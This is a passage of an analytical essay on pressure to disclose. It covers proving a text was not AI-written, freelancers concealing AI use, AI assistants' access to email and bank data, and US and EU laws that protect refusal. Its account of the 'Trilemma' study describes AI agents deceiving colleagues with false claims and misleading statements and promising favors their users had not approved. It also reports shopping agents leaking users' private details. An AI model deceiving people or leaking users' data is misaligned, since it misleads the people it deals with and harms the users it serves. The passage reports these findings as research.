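In October, the Quebec novelist Thélyson Orélien gave up trying to prove that AI had not written his novel, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026). The novel was already out of contention for the Prix Goncourt, a leading French literary prize. A German publisher later canceled its edition, citing undisclosed AI use. Orélien was also accused of plagiarism, so it is unclear how much the lack of proof hurt him.

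These cases show that drafts do not always clear an author, but they may exaggerate how often drafts fail, because an author whose records quickly satisfy her agent is unlikely to make the news. In the Falade and O'Connor Mertens cases, suspicion began with an editor's questions or a detector's score. Nobody is known to have doubted either author merely for not volunteering a record, although the theory of unraveling would predict such doubt.

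### Admitting AI use

It is hard to get people to admit using AI, but an admission needs less proof than a denial, since few people would falsely confess to something that counts against them.

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 US freelancers on Upwork to identify objects in 50 blurred images. After each answer, they saw an AI system's suggestion, which was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it. A personnel specialist would rate them, and good ratings improved their chances of another job at twice the pay. For one group, the specialist saw only how many final answers were right. For the others, she also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

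Workers whose AI use was private changed their answers on 30.5% of images and got 79.1% right. When the specialist could see their AI use, they changed their answers on 26.2% and got 76.4% right. They changed their answers less often and got fewer right even though Almog had told them the specialist would judge only how accurately they were likely to do the same AI-assisted task again. Telling some workers that the specialist had already heard about their good track records made no difference.

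Their fear was reasonable, at least judging by how they treated one another. Almog later asked returning workers to rate their colleagues, and paid the raters more if they ended up with an accurate partner. On average, they lowered a colleague's rating slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer.

Almog also asked the workers whose AI use was visible whether he could mention it in public feedback on their profiles. If anyone objected, he would leave it out of everyone's feedback, so that no one would look suspicious for refusing. About 30% objected.

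Freelancers can often avoid this penalty by saying nothing. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers and found that 16 (39%) disclosed AI use only when a client asked. Only five routinely disclosed it without being asked. In their surveys, 26% of clients expected freelancers to volunteer this information, but only 9% of freelancers said they would.

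Some silence about AI use looks like concealment but is a misunderstanding. Most of those interviewed thought AI use was too ordinary to mention, like using an email program, and did not cite fear as a reason for keeping quiet. Nearly two thirds of freelancers also believed that clients could usually recognize AI work, and some took a client's silence as permission. Clients were much less sure, rating their confidence in recognizing it at 3.1 out of 5 on average.

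When a client penalizes AI use, a freelancer can earn more by hiding it. Suppose she has used AI on a $100 job. If she admits it, the client will pay only $80. If she says nothing and the client finds out, she gets nothing. Leaving aside conscience and reputation, she does better on average by keeping quiet if the chance of discovery is below 20%. If the client would also pay nothing after an admission, she does better by keeping quiet unless discovery is certain. Hwang and colleagues found that freelancers who imagined working under a ban reasoned this way, because disclosure would only confirm that they had broken it.

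The novelist Coral Hart, who says she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025, openly advises other authors not to disclose their use of AI, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026).

Some teachers have removed the penalty for using AI, so their students have little reason to hide it. In one Florida course, according to Grammarly, students had to revise an AI-generated essay to express their own views while the company's Authorship tool tracked their changes. An instructor writing for Times Higher Education has students put text copied from AI in bold.

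### If records became cheap and reliable

Suppose a teacher bans AI, and 60 of her 100 students write their own essays while 40 use AI. She cannot tell the essays apart, so without records she gives each student a 60% chance of being honest. If reliable records are no burden to keep and share, all 60 honest students will show theirs, and she can infer that the 40 who don't used AI.

The table shows what happens if only some honest students can produce a record. The second row uses the 40% take-up from Florida's voluntary trial as an illustration.

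| Honest students who show a record | Students without one | Share of those without one who are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 60 | 100 | 60% |
| 24 of 60 | 76 | 47% |
| 54 of 60 | 46 | 13% |
| 60 of 60 | 40 | 0% |

As in Dye's model, a missing record is weak evidence against a student when 40% of students keep records. It becomes strong evidence only when nearly every honest student keeps them.

If the rules allow some AI use and the records show how much each student used, unraveling can go further. Students who used AI only to check grammar will disclose first, followed by those who had it write whole paragraphs.

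### What slows the process

Process records are not yet reliable, because a student can generate an essay on one device and slowly type it out on another. The *WriteHuman* page on the Chrome Web Store, which advertises a replay tool for Google Docs, raises this objection itself. Suppose ten of the 40 students who used AI fake a record this way. If all 60 honest students also show one, 86% of the records are genuine, so a record is less convincing than it would be without the fakes. But everyone without a record has still used AI, so withholding one is no safer.

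Faking matters more when few honest students keep records. With 24 genuine records and ten fakes, 71% of students with a record are honest, compared with 55% of those without one. That gap of 16 points would be 53 if nobody could fake a record. An AI agent that can operate a computer might also do the typing, with pauses and corrections. Records could then lose their value, as cover letters did.

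People also disagree about what a good record looks like. In the survey by Hwang and colleagues, 39% of clients wanted freelancers to use AI as much as possible, while 14% discouraged it entirely. Clients considered coming up with ideas a major use of AI, but many freelancers considered it minor. A record that reassures one client could put off another, so freelancers who don't know a client's views have less reason to volunteer one.

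Finally, some honest people dislike being recorded. A log made to prove authorship also records how slowly someone writes and how often she starts over. One Florida student thought the value of Authorship depended on whether it "fosters learning rather than just surveillance". The trial doesn't show how common this worry was, because students who didn't use the tool may have seen no benefit in it.

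Researchers would need to study courses where records are optional but common to find out whether teachers are starting to treat a missing record as an admission of AI use. They could check whether teachers investigate students without a record more often than similar students with one, and whether the difference grows as more of the class takes part. If universities move straight from optional to required records, this test will no longer be possible, because a student without a record will be in trouble for breaking a rule, whatever her teacher suspects about how she wrote the essay.

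## Giving AI assistants access to personal data

A drafting log shows how someone wrote one document, but an AI assistant can hold years of her conversations and, if she lets it, read her email, calendar and bank statements. She has to decide separately whether the company may train its models on her chats, whether the assistant may remember what she tells it, and whether it may use her other accounts. Each decision has its own default, and she loses something different by refusing each one.

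### Training on chats

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares the terms of six US developers. The Stanford researchers read 28 privacy policies and related documents as they stood in May 2025, and added a change Anthropic made that September.

| Developer | Trains on consumer chats by default | Clear way to refuse | Remembers users between chats |
|---|---|---|---|
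| Amazon | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Yes, since September 2025 | Yes | Not stated |
| Google | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot. For Google, the researchers list a way to opt out in their table but write in their text that they found no clear one.

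Until September 2025, Anthropic trained only on the chats of users who had explicitly agreed. It now trains on chats unless the user objects. It keeps the chats of users who object for 30 days and everyone else's for five years.

OpenAI users can refuse training on their data by turning off "Improve the model for everyone". The security news site Xcelcor checked OpenAI's help pages in December 2026 and reported in *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) that this setting also covers data from connected apps and the actions of Dots, OpenAI's new personal agents. OpenAI applies separate limits to data from Google apps. Its web browser, described in *ChatGPT Atlas*, has another setting, off by default, that allows training on the pages a user visits.

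In 2025, King and colleagues found that only Microsoft described removing personal details from chats before training. OpenAI now also says it tries to remove personal identifiers from its training data wherever possible.

A ChatGPT user who doesn't let OpenAI train models on her chats can still use memory and connected accounts, because these have separate settings. She can also open a temporary chat, which OpenAI does not use for training or add to her history, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

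### Letting an assistant remember

In 2025 both OpenAI and Microsoft had memory on by default. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI made ChatGPT's standard answers more personal and added a control that shows some of the memories and past chats behind an answer. Users can correct or delete a memory. The assistant still works without memory, but the user has to explain her situation again in each new conversation.

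People may reveal more than they planned as a conversation goes on. *Chatbot Confessions*, by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, found private data in 8% of 100,342 chats that users had made public through shared links. In the longer chats, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation. People who share chats publicly may be less careful than others, or may choose to share their less private chats, so the 8% may not apply to chats in general.

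Deleting what an assistant has learned is harder with Dots. A dot shares memories with ChatGPT, but users cannot view, edit or delete its individual memories. Xcelcor notes that turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing, but the dot keeps what it already has. Refusing access from the start therefore protects users more than withdrawing it later.

### Connecting accounts

Assistants cannot read a user's other accounts until she connects them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it let ChatGPT read Gmail, Google Contacts and Google Calendar with the user's permission, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is inside your Gmail inbox and reviewing your calendar*. By June 2026 OpenAI was warning on its help pages that ChatGPT might make an indexed copy of the connected content, according to the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026). If memory is on, ChatGPT may use that content to personalize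 other answers, so someone who accepted memory when it covered only her chats could be agreeing to much more when she connects her email.

In 2026 OpenAI also began a preview that lets some US subscribers connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT. Digital Watch's *OpenAI tests financial data integration in ChatGPT* reports that the preview supports more than 12,000 financial institutions, and that users can disconnect accounts and delete financial memories. Temporary chats cannot access the accounts. Ridhi Shetty of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told The Record that OpenAI's announcement did not address whether the data could eventually be used for advertising.

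Personal agents need broader access because they are meant to act without waiting for instructions. Meta launched one called Muse on September 8, 2026. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026), a vice president at Meta, writes that Muse is "most useful when you connect it to your email and other systems". Each user gets a computer in the cloud, where Muse stores her data and the credentials for any service she connects. Meta sends limited data out of that computer to run the AI model and monitor the system. King and colleagues reviewed Meta's policies before Muse existed, so their findings on training may not apply to it.

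OpenAI launched Dots three weeks later. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) reports that a dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. When the user is not working with it, the dot reads her connected apps to look for ways to help. Since December 2 it has also been able to sign in to websites with her saved passwords. She approves each login, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires.

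A user can limit a dot without giving it up. She can disconnect her password manager, make the dot ask before it opens each new site, or pause the dot. OpenAI also makes users take over for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money. A dot without access to her email cannot answer her messages, but it can still do tasks that don't require email.

### Defaults and lost function

Most users keep the default, especially when they cannot see its effect, as with training. King and colleagues also found that developers typically exclude business customers' chats from training unless the customer opts in. So the companies can provide the service without training on the chats. Businesses have lawyers who read contracts and can take large orders elsewhere, which may explain why they get the more protective default.

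Anthropic could test how much the default matters by comparing the share of users who let it train on their chats just before and just after the switch. The product was largely the same in both periods, so a large jump would mean most users were following the default rather than expressing a firm preference.

The pressure to connect accounts comes mainly from what the assistant can't do without them. Reynar describes an early tester whose dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication. It prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. Without access to his records, the dot would have missed the problem.

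Suppose a user would give up $20 a month to keep an assistant out of her email. She refuses access if it would save her $10 worth of time a month, but accepts if a better assistant would save her $30 worth. Refusing now means giving up more, although nobody thinks worse of people who refuse. A rule against penalizing refusal would not help her, because the assistant cannot sort mail it cannot read. She would benefit more from an option to share only the messages that a task requires.

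An insurer, employer or lender that asked to see applicants' assistant data might suspect those who declined of hiding something and give them worse terms. King and colleagues studied developers' policies, so their findings cannot show whether this happens. As in Dye's model, the suspicion should be weak while many people have no assistant, turn memory off or use temporary chats, and so have little or no data to share.

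Chat histories are poor evidence because an applicant could fill hers with conversations about saving money and going to the gym. Data from a linked bank account are more credible because the bank supplies them. To test whether lenders are suspicious of applicants who refuse to link an account, researchers could send them matched applications that differ only in whether the applicant agrees to do so. They would also need to vary whether the lender knows that the applicant has an account to link.

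### How other people's data lowers the price

Refusing to share personal data protects a person less when other people share theirs. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a market in which each user's data reveal something about other users. Once other people's data have revealed a user's information, she has less reason to protect it and will accept a lower price for her own data.

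Suppose two housemates' spending habits have a correlation of 0.8. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one person's habits that the other's data explain, which is 0.8² = 0.64, or 64%. If one of them shares her data, the other's refusal protects only the remaining 36%. Let each housemate value complete privacy at $10, and let her loss be proportional to what the company learns:

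| | If the other housemate refuses | If the other housemate sells |
|---|---|---|
| Her loss if she refuses | $0 | $6.40 |
| Her loss if she sells, before payment | $10 | $10 |
| Lowest price she would accept | $10 | $3.60 |

A company can buy both housemates' data for $4 each if each housemate expects the other to sell. It pays $8 in total, and the housemates lose privacy worth $20. If the data are worth $12 to the company, it gains $4 after payment and the housemates lose $12 between them. Together, the company and the housemates are $8 worse off than if nobody had sold.

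The housemates could avoid this by agreeing to refuse. Neither would want to break the agreement for $4, because being the only seller would cost her $10. In the earlier example of workers selling records of their work, each gained by selling, no matter what the other did, so a similar agreement would have been harder to keep. Millions of strangers who use the same assistant cannot easily make such an agreement.

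Acemoglu and colleagues identify conditions under which shutting down a data market would leave people better off. They find that competition between platforms does not correct the low prices for data and may make matters worse. They propose a scheme in which an intermediary handles the sharing.

Assistants rarely pay for data in cash, so a low price here means that people grant access in return for a small convenience. The effect depends on how strongly other people's data correlates with a person's own. At a correlation of 0.3, other people's data would explain only 9% of the variation, and refusing access would protect the other 91%. A person can still protect an unusual fact about herself, such as a rare illness, if nobody else has written about it.

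When someone connects his inbox to an AI assistant, the assistant can also read what other people wrote to him. Even if his sister refuses to use any assistant, his can read her messages to him, because the settings on her account don't protect the copies in his. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* asks what happens to the data of a user's family and employer.

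### Agents that disclose for their users

A user who gives an agent access to personal data must also rely on it to decide what to tell others. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) tested this in a simulated company where AI agents assigned work for four employees. Two employees, Alice and Carol, had told colleagues in private messages that they wanted to avoid working with Bob, who had harassed them, but one of them had to work with him. The agents could read these messages, and the agent running the discussion pressed anyone who refused a task for "the actual obstacle".

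An agent for Alice or Carol could reveal the private preference, give a misleading reason, decline to explain, or accept the task with Bob. The researchers varied how strictly they told the agents to keep private information confidential. They ran seven openly available models ten times at each level of strictness, which gave 140 agents per level.

| Confidentiality instruction | Revealed the preference | Made a false claim | Misled with true statements | Did not deceive |
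|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
| General | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| Strict | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

(The last three columns do not add up to 100% because some agents did not try to avoid Bob.)

The instructions protected the secret but also led to more deception. Many agents claimed that Alice or Carol was better suited to the other task, although they had read messages showing she was unprepared for it. In a further test with five models, telling agents never to lie for the employee did not reduce false claims. Some agents promised favors that their employees had not approved.

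The agents protected other private information less well. Alice had also admitted privately that she was unprepared for the other task. Even under the strict instruction, 16% of agents revealed that an employee was unprepared, compared with 25% without any instruction. Agents seemed to treat an employee's lack of preparation as ordinary work information.

Under the general instruction, only 16 of the 70 runs ended with a workable assignment. Confidentiality was one obstacle, and another was that both employees wanted the same task and usually neither agent would give way. Taraz and colleagues used a single scenario built to create this conflict, so the percentages do not show how often agents would reveal secrets or deceive people in ordinary work.

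Because the questions were repeated, an agent that declined to explain held up the meeting, whereas a sender in the guessing game could skip without giving a reason. Some agents treated the question as permission to mention that the obstacle was a colleague. But unraveling requires verifiable disclosure, and these agents could lie.

### Agents that reveal too much online

Shopping agents can disclose private facts without anyone asking. In *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web*, researchers at the browser company Brave gave agents 180 shopping tasks on Amazon and eBay. Each agent also received chats, emails or other personal information, only some of which was relevant. For example, one user wants a glucose test, and his files also show that he is divorced. An agent could reveal the divorce by typing it into a search box, or hint at it through the products and filters it clicks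 on.

Across 1,080 runs, agents disclosed irrelevant information more often through what they clicked than through what they typed. Telling them to protect privacy did not stop these disclosures and sometimes made the problem worse. In the simulated company, by contrast, a strict instruction almost eliminated disclosure of the main secret. That secret was easier to identify, and the agents had to keep it out of written messages rather than out of a long series of clicks.

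When Brave's researchers removed the irrelevant information before the agent started, its success rate rose by up to 17.9%. A user may therefore be able to refuse some access without making the agent less useful. Brave is developing its own privacy-focused agent, so it has a commercial interest in this result. It tested older models (GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini), and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant details.

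Asking users to approve messages is not a complete safeguard. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, asked 300 people to write a message and then compare it with an AI agent's version. In one scenario, the agent's message revealed another job candidate's traumatic experience. Nearly half of the participants preferred the agent's version or thought both were good. If participants had sent the versions they liked, the rate of harmful disclosure would have risen from 15.7% to between 38.4% and 55.0%, depending on how one counts those who liked both.

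The researchers deliberately chose agent messages that contained sensitive information, so these figures do not measure how often agents leak it. Participants learned that the study was about privacy only after making their choices. The results show that people can miss a leak when they are judging whether a message is well written.

### Cheaper requests and checks

AI agents could also cause the unraveling Peppet predicted, by making personal records easy to request, send and check. A landlord with 200 applicants has no time to read a year of bank transactions for each. Her AI agent could request and check them all, and each applicant's agent could find and send them in seconds. An applicant who didn't share them could no longer say that nobody had asked or that the paperwork was too much trouble.

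On the 0-to-100 scale used earlier, senders stay silent if their scores are below twice the cost of disclosure. If the cost is 10, the threshold is 20. If 8 of that 10 is effort and 2 is dislike of sharing, an agent that removes the effort lowers the threshold to 4. If only 2 is effort, the threshold falls only to 16. Automation would therefore increase disclosure most where people now stay silent because sharing is inconvenient. Proofs that reveal a single fact, such as whether someone earns enough to pay the rent, could also reduce the dislike of sharing.

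The landlord would still need evidence from a reliable source. The agents in Taraz and colleagues' experiment sometimes made false claims to help their users, so she could not simply trust an applicant's agent. A direct link to the bank would let her check the payments, but only for applicants whose records the link could reach.

Developers could weaken this process by having assistants refuse such requests by default. If 90% of people kept that setting whatever their records showed, receivers would still rate someone who discloses nothing at almost 49 out of 100, as they do when 90% have nothing to disclose. People who refuse would be protected because so many others kept the default. That protection would shrink if landlords offered discounts large enough to make people with good records change the setting.

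## Laws that protect a refusal to disclose

Laws can give people who refuse to disclose stronger protection than default settings can. Peppet compared three kinds of rule. A don't-ask rule bars the receiver from requesting information, a don't-tell rule bars the sender from volunteering it, and a don't-use rule bars the receiver from acting on it.

### Three kinds of rule

US employers face many don't-ask rules. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids them to ask job applicants about disabilities, and various states forbid questions about religion or politics. Peppet thinks such rules rarely prevent unraveling, because applicants with a good answer can volunteer it, which makes the others' silence look bad. He quotes the economist Robert Frank, who concluded that a law against asking applicants whether they plan to have children would also have to stop them from volunteering the information.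 Peppet also cites a study in which applicants very often revealed facts on their résumés that they didn't have to.

Frank's argument assumes that the receiver notices what is missing. In the guessing game, many receivers were too generous to silent senders until they had repeatedly seen the hidden numbers. A don't-ask rule should therefore protect a tenant better against someone letting out a spare room than against a company with thousands of apartments.

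Rules against disclosure work for bank examinations. US law forbids banks and their examiners from discussing the results in public. If healthy banks could publish good reports, depositors would move their money to them, and weaker banks that might have recovered with help would fail. Because every bank has to keep quiet, depositors learn nothing from a bank's silence.

It would be much harder to stop individuals from disclosing information. Banks are used to close regulation, but the First Amendment protects what people say about themselves, and Peppet thinks a ban on describing oneself in a résumé would be unconstitutional. People who want to exchange information also find other ways to do it. Some elite US colleges promise to ignore applicants' finances and refuse applications that mention them. But Peppet, citing a study by Matthew Kim, explains that a college can still favor students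 who apply early. Early applicants must commit before they can compare financial aid offers, so they tend to need less aid.

A don't-use rule removes the reason to disclose. If an insurer must charge the same price whatever a test shows, customers with good results gain nothing by sharing them, so they don't put pressure on others by disclosing first. The rule must cover a refusal to disclose as well as the information itself. US judges, for example, must tell jurors not to hold a defendant's refusal to testify against him. Peppet considers don't-use rules the most likely to work, but they are hard to enforce because nobody can see why a juror or a manager reached a decision.

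In a footnote, Peppet mentions "don't know" rules, which prevent even the sender from retrieving the information. James Miller and Lixin Gao proposed that presidents keep encrypted diaries that they could not open themselves. A president who could not release his diary during a scandal would not look guilty for withholding it because, in Dye's terms, he could prove that he had nothing to show.

### Who gains and who loses

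Suppose a health insurer pays out $500 a year for half of its customers and $1,500 for the other half, and charges only what it expects to pay out. A new test can tell the two groups apart.

| | Low-cost customer pays | High-cost customer pays |
|---|---|---|
| No test | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Voluntary test | $500 | $1,500, with or without taking it |
| Don't-use rule, everyone stays | $1,000 | $1,000 |
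| Don't-use rule, low-cost customers leave | Nothing, but has no insurance | $1,500 |

The last row shows how the rule can backfire. If low-cost customers would pay at most $900 for insurance, they leave when it costs $1,000. High-cost customers then pay as much as they would have with the test, and low-cost customers go without insurance that was worth $400 more to them than it cost to provide. If only half of the low-cost customers leave, the premium rises to $1,167, which may drive out more of them. The rule is safer where people have to buy insurance, as drivers do, or where a subsidy makes it worth buying.

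The economist George Stigler, whom Peppet quotes, argued in 1980 that protecting silence is inefficient. When differences between people are harder to measure, he wrote, "their treatment becomes more uniform", so good credit risks pay for bad ones. He added that defaulting on loans, embezzling and shirking also become a little easier. On this view, prices that reflect each person's cost are fairer to those who cost less and give everyone else a reason to improve. Posner belongs to the same tradition, but Peppet quotes him on whether the law can protect such facts at all.

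That last benefit depends on whether people can change what the receiver measures. Monitored drivers had about 30% fewer claims, so a ban on using driving data could lead to more accidents. If a reckless driver could cut her cost to the insurer from $1,500 to $1,100 by driving more carefully, an insurer that saw the change could lower her premium by $400. If all drivers paid the same premium, she would save almost nothing. People with an inherited disease, however, can't change the fact that they inherited it.

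Part of the case for a don't-use rule is that it protects customers against turning out to be expensive to insure, a protection the test in effect takes away. Before anyone takes the test, each customer is equally likely to belong to either group. She pays $1,000 for certain under a common premium, but either $500 or $1,500 if the test sets her premium. The average is the same, but most people who buy insurance do so because they dislike such gambles.

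Another argument is that equal treatment means some traits should not count against a person even when they accurately predict her costs. Peppet notes that the strong don't-use rules cover race, gender and genes, where legislators already agreed that discrimination was wrong. These rules came more from debates about discrimination than from debates about privacy.

People who gain from disclosure have good reason to oppose such rules. In the example, a don't-use rule costs each low-cost customer $500 a year compared with the voluntary test. Peppet expected the supporters of disclosure to include powerful, educated and affluent people, and the opponents to be privacy advocates and people with something to hide, whom legislators could easily ignore. Each new request for data can also look reasonable by itself, as a request for driving data does when it comes with a discount for careful driving.

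Legislators have sometimes acted quickly. California, New York and Connecticut restricted the tracking of rental cars soon after the first complaints, and several states barred employers from requiring implanted identification chips before any employer had tried this. Such rules are probably easier to pass before many people benefit from disclosure. About a fifth of US car insurance customers now let their insurer monitor their driving, so a ban on using driving data would threaten discounts that millions of people already have.

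### Genetic tests

Congress considered the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) for more than a decade before passing it in 2008. It covers employers and health insurers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA)*. The act does not stop life insurers from asking about genetic tests.

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) bars employers from requesting, requiring or buying employees' genetic information, and from letting it affect hiring, firing, pay or other conditions of work (U.S. Code). A separate part of the act bars health plans from requesting or requiring a genetic test (*United States Statutes at Large*).

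The act also deals with one kind of data externality, because its definition of an employee's genetic information includes her relatives' tests and illnesses. If an employee has disclosed nothing and her sister publishes a worrying result, the employer may not hold that result against the employee.

The ban on acquiring genetic information has six exceptions, which cover accidental requests for family medical history, voluntary health programs, medical leave, publicly available documents such as newspapers, monitoring for the effects of toxic substances, and forensic laboratories. Even then, the employer may not use what it learns against the employee. A manager who buys a newspaper and reads that an employee's father died of an inherited disease has not broken the law, but he would break it by firing her for that reason.

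GINA's effect on employers' behavior is hard to measure. Peppet points out that the act passed before most consumers could easily get genetic information, so there was little earlier discrimination to compare against. Congress had a few examples of past abuse, including genetic screening of job applicants at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. Peppet also reports that many people doubted whether regulators could fully prevent employers and insurers from using genetic information.

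Congress hoped that the law would make people less afraid to take genetic tests. Without such a law, a person can protect herself by staying ignorant, since an insurer cannot blame her for withholding a result she doesn't have. But she then misses any treatment the test might have led to. This is an efficiency argument for a don't-use rule, and the premiums in the example above do not capture it.

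### Lie detectors

The U.S. *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* goes further than GINA. A private employer generally may not require, request or suggest a lie detector test. It also may not use or accept the results of one, or punish a worker or reject an applicant for refusing. An applicant who pays for his own test gains nothing by bringing the result to an interview, because the employer has to ignore it. The law achieves much of what a don't-tell rule would, without restricting what the applicant may say.

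Workers cannot sign these rights away, except in a written settlement of a pending case. Otherwise, employers could put a waiver into every job contract, and refusing to sign it would itself raise suspicion. The statute sets a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and workers can sue for reinstatement and lost wages.

The act does not apply to government employers. The U.S. Department of Labor lists further exemptions for some applicants to security firms and drug companies, and for employees whom a firm reasonably suspects of involvement in a theft or similar loss. These exemptions cover jobs where dishonesty could be especially harmful, or cases where the firm already has some evidence against the person.

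Employers appear to have replaced many of the banned polygraph tests with written "integrity tests", which no federal law regulated. According to FindLaw, a legal information site, an estimated 70% to 80% of the four million polygraph tests given each year before the ban were used to choose new staff. By 1990, about 6,000 organizations were giving up to five million integrity tests a year. These are rough estimates, and employers might have adopted the written tests anyway because they were cheap. But the ban did not reduce employers' wish to know whom they could trust. Rhode Island responded by allowing integrity tests as long as they were not the "primary basis" for a decision.

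### The price of refusing a health questionnaire

Many US employers run wellness programs, which ask staff about their health or measure things like blood pressure and may reward them for taking part. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) normally forbids employers to require medical examinations that the job does not call for, but it allows "voluntary" ones as part of a health program. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) has a similar exception, which also requires written authorization, but neither law defines "voluntary".

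An employer can charge an employee more for leaving the questionnaire blank, whatever her answers would have been. A rule against discriminating on the basis of those answers doesn't prevent this, so it may also need to be paired with a limit on incentives.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces both laws, used to say that employers could not offer any incentive for protected medical information. In 2016 it began to allow incentives of up to 30% of the cost of insuring one employee. AARP, an organization for older Americans, sued. It accepted that some incentives might be lawful but argued that 30% left many employees without a real choice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, defended incentives and considered the EEOC's rules too restrictive in many ways.

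In *AARP v. United States Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (2017), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the agency had not justified its 30% figure. The EEOC had borrowed the figure from a health insurance law that does not require participation to be voluntary. It had also cited "current insurance rates" without analyzing them, and relied on a letter in which the American Heart Association called the incentive "not entirely consistent with voluntary".

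Bates also criticized the EEOC for ignoring how the charge would affect employees' finances. Commenters on the rule had calculated that 30% came to about $1,800 a year, roughly two months' rent, and would double what most employees paid for health insurance. An employee earning $23,000 would lose almost 8% of her pay by refusing, while one earning $57,000 would lose about 3%. People with disabilities have lower incomes on average, so the rule could have put the most pressure on the group the ADA is meant to protect. An employer could charge another 30% if the employee's spouse refused to disclose health information.

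AARP called the decision "a tremendous victory for workers". But Bates did not say how large an incentive could be. He called voluntariness "a matter of degree" and thought the agency was better placed than a court to set the limit, provided it had evidence. The EEOC had evidence that incentives increase participation, but none showing at what point persuasion becomes coercion.

As with driver monitoring, it also matters whether the incentive is a real discount or a penalty for silence. Suppose an employee would give up $500 a year to keep her medical history private. If her employer cuts her premium by $1,800 for answering the questionnaire, she answers it and is $1,300 better off. If her employer raises everyone's premium by $1,800 but waives the increase for those who answer, she answers it and is $500 worse off than before. Federal insurance rules count both arrangements as a "reward".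 A cap of 2%, or about $120, would let her refuse under either arrangement. The employer of one AARP member in the case was offering roughly that amount.

Bates first left the rules in force to avoid disrupting health plans already in effect, then struck down the incentive provisions effective January 2019. The EEOC's *Removal of Final GINA Wellness Rule Vacated by Court* (2018) deleted the GINA provision. The agency later proposed allowing only a very small incentive for programs that reward participation rather than a health result, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' alerts. It withdrew that proposal at the start of the Biden administration, as Thomson Reuters' *EEOC Withdraws Proposed Regulations Addressing ADA and GINA Wellness Program Incentives* reported.

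The EEOC had still given employers no meaningful guidance on the size of wellness incentives more than five years after removing the 2016 limits, according to NT Lakis' *EEOC Officially Rescinds ADA GINA Interpretive Guidance on Wellness Plan Incentives*. Other federal departments relaxed their enforcement of one rule on wellness rewards in August 2026, but that rule concerned whether employers must backdate rewards, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Quitting Cold Turkey* (2026). Employees have a right to refuse to disclose, but federal law does not clearly limit what an employer may charge them for refusing.

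### Why employees can rarely consent in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, addresses pressure to disclose by limiting when consent is valid. An organization needs a legal ground to process personal data, and consent counts as one only if the person gives it freely. According to the regulation's preamble, consent is not free if the person cannot refuse or withdraw it without suffering for it, and organizations should not rely on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power.

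Employment is a standard example of such an imbalance. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised in 2020 that employees are unlikely to be able to refuse their employer without fearing the consequences. It still accepted consent as valid in some cases, such as when a film crew wants to record part of an office and employees who decline to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere for the day.

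An employer can still collect data on other grounds, such as a legal duty or a legitimate interest that outweighs the employee's interests. Its case then depends on whether it needs the data, regardless of whether the employee signed a consent form. In 2019 the Greek regulator fined the accounting firm PwC €150,000, in part because it had relied on its employees' consent when that was not the proper ground. Meta's decision to leave European staff out of its recording program also suggests that the law has some effect, although Meta cited worker protections as well as privacy law.

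The European approach suits cases where an employer could present pressure as a request. Its drawback is that even employees who want to share their data cannot always make the arrangement lawful by agreeing to it. Regulators also have the difficult job of deciding what an employer needs.

### California's new workplace laws

On September 30, 2026, Governor Newsom signed four laws on AI at work, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). One of them, Assembly Bill 1331, generally prohibits surveillance in workplace bathrooms. Another, Assembly Bill 1883, restricts AI tools that infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026) describes the second law as a ban on using such tools, with exemptions for industries subject to federal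 law or contracts, among others. The EU AI Act has banned most emotion recognition at work since February 2025.

A ban on a monitoring tool protects workers better than a right to refuse it, because nobody has to stand out by refusing. It also prevents enthusiastic colleagues from making the monitoring look normal. But employers could switch to methods the law does not cover, as they did after the polygraph ban.

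Senate Bill 947 bars employers from disciplining or dismissing someone based solely on an automated system's output. If they rely mainly on that output, a person must confirm the decision with other relevant information. This is weaker than a rule against using the output at all, since employers may still consider it. Senate Bill 951 requires employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff. The state's labor federation sponsored both Senate bills, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed them because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

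As Xinhua describes them, none of the four laws gives employees a right to refuse when their employer records their ordinary work to train AI. In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center said that employers' electronic monitoring had been a "wild west" and that much remained to be done.

### Rules for recordings and assistant data

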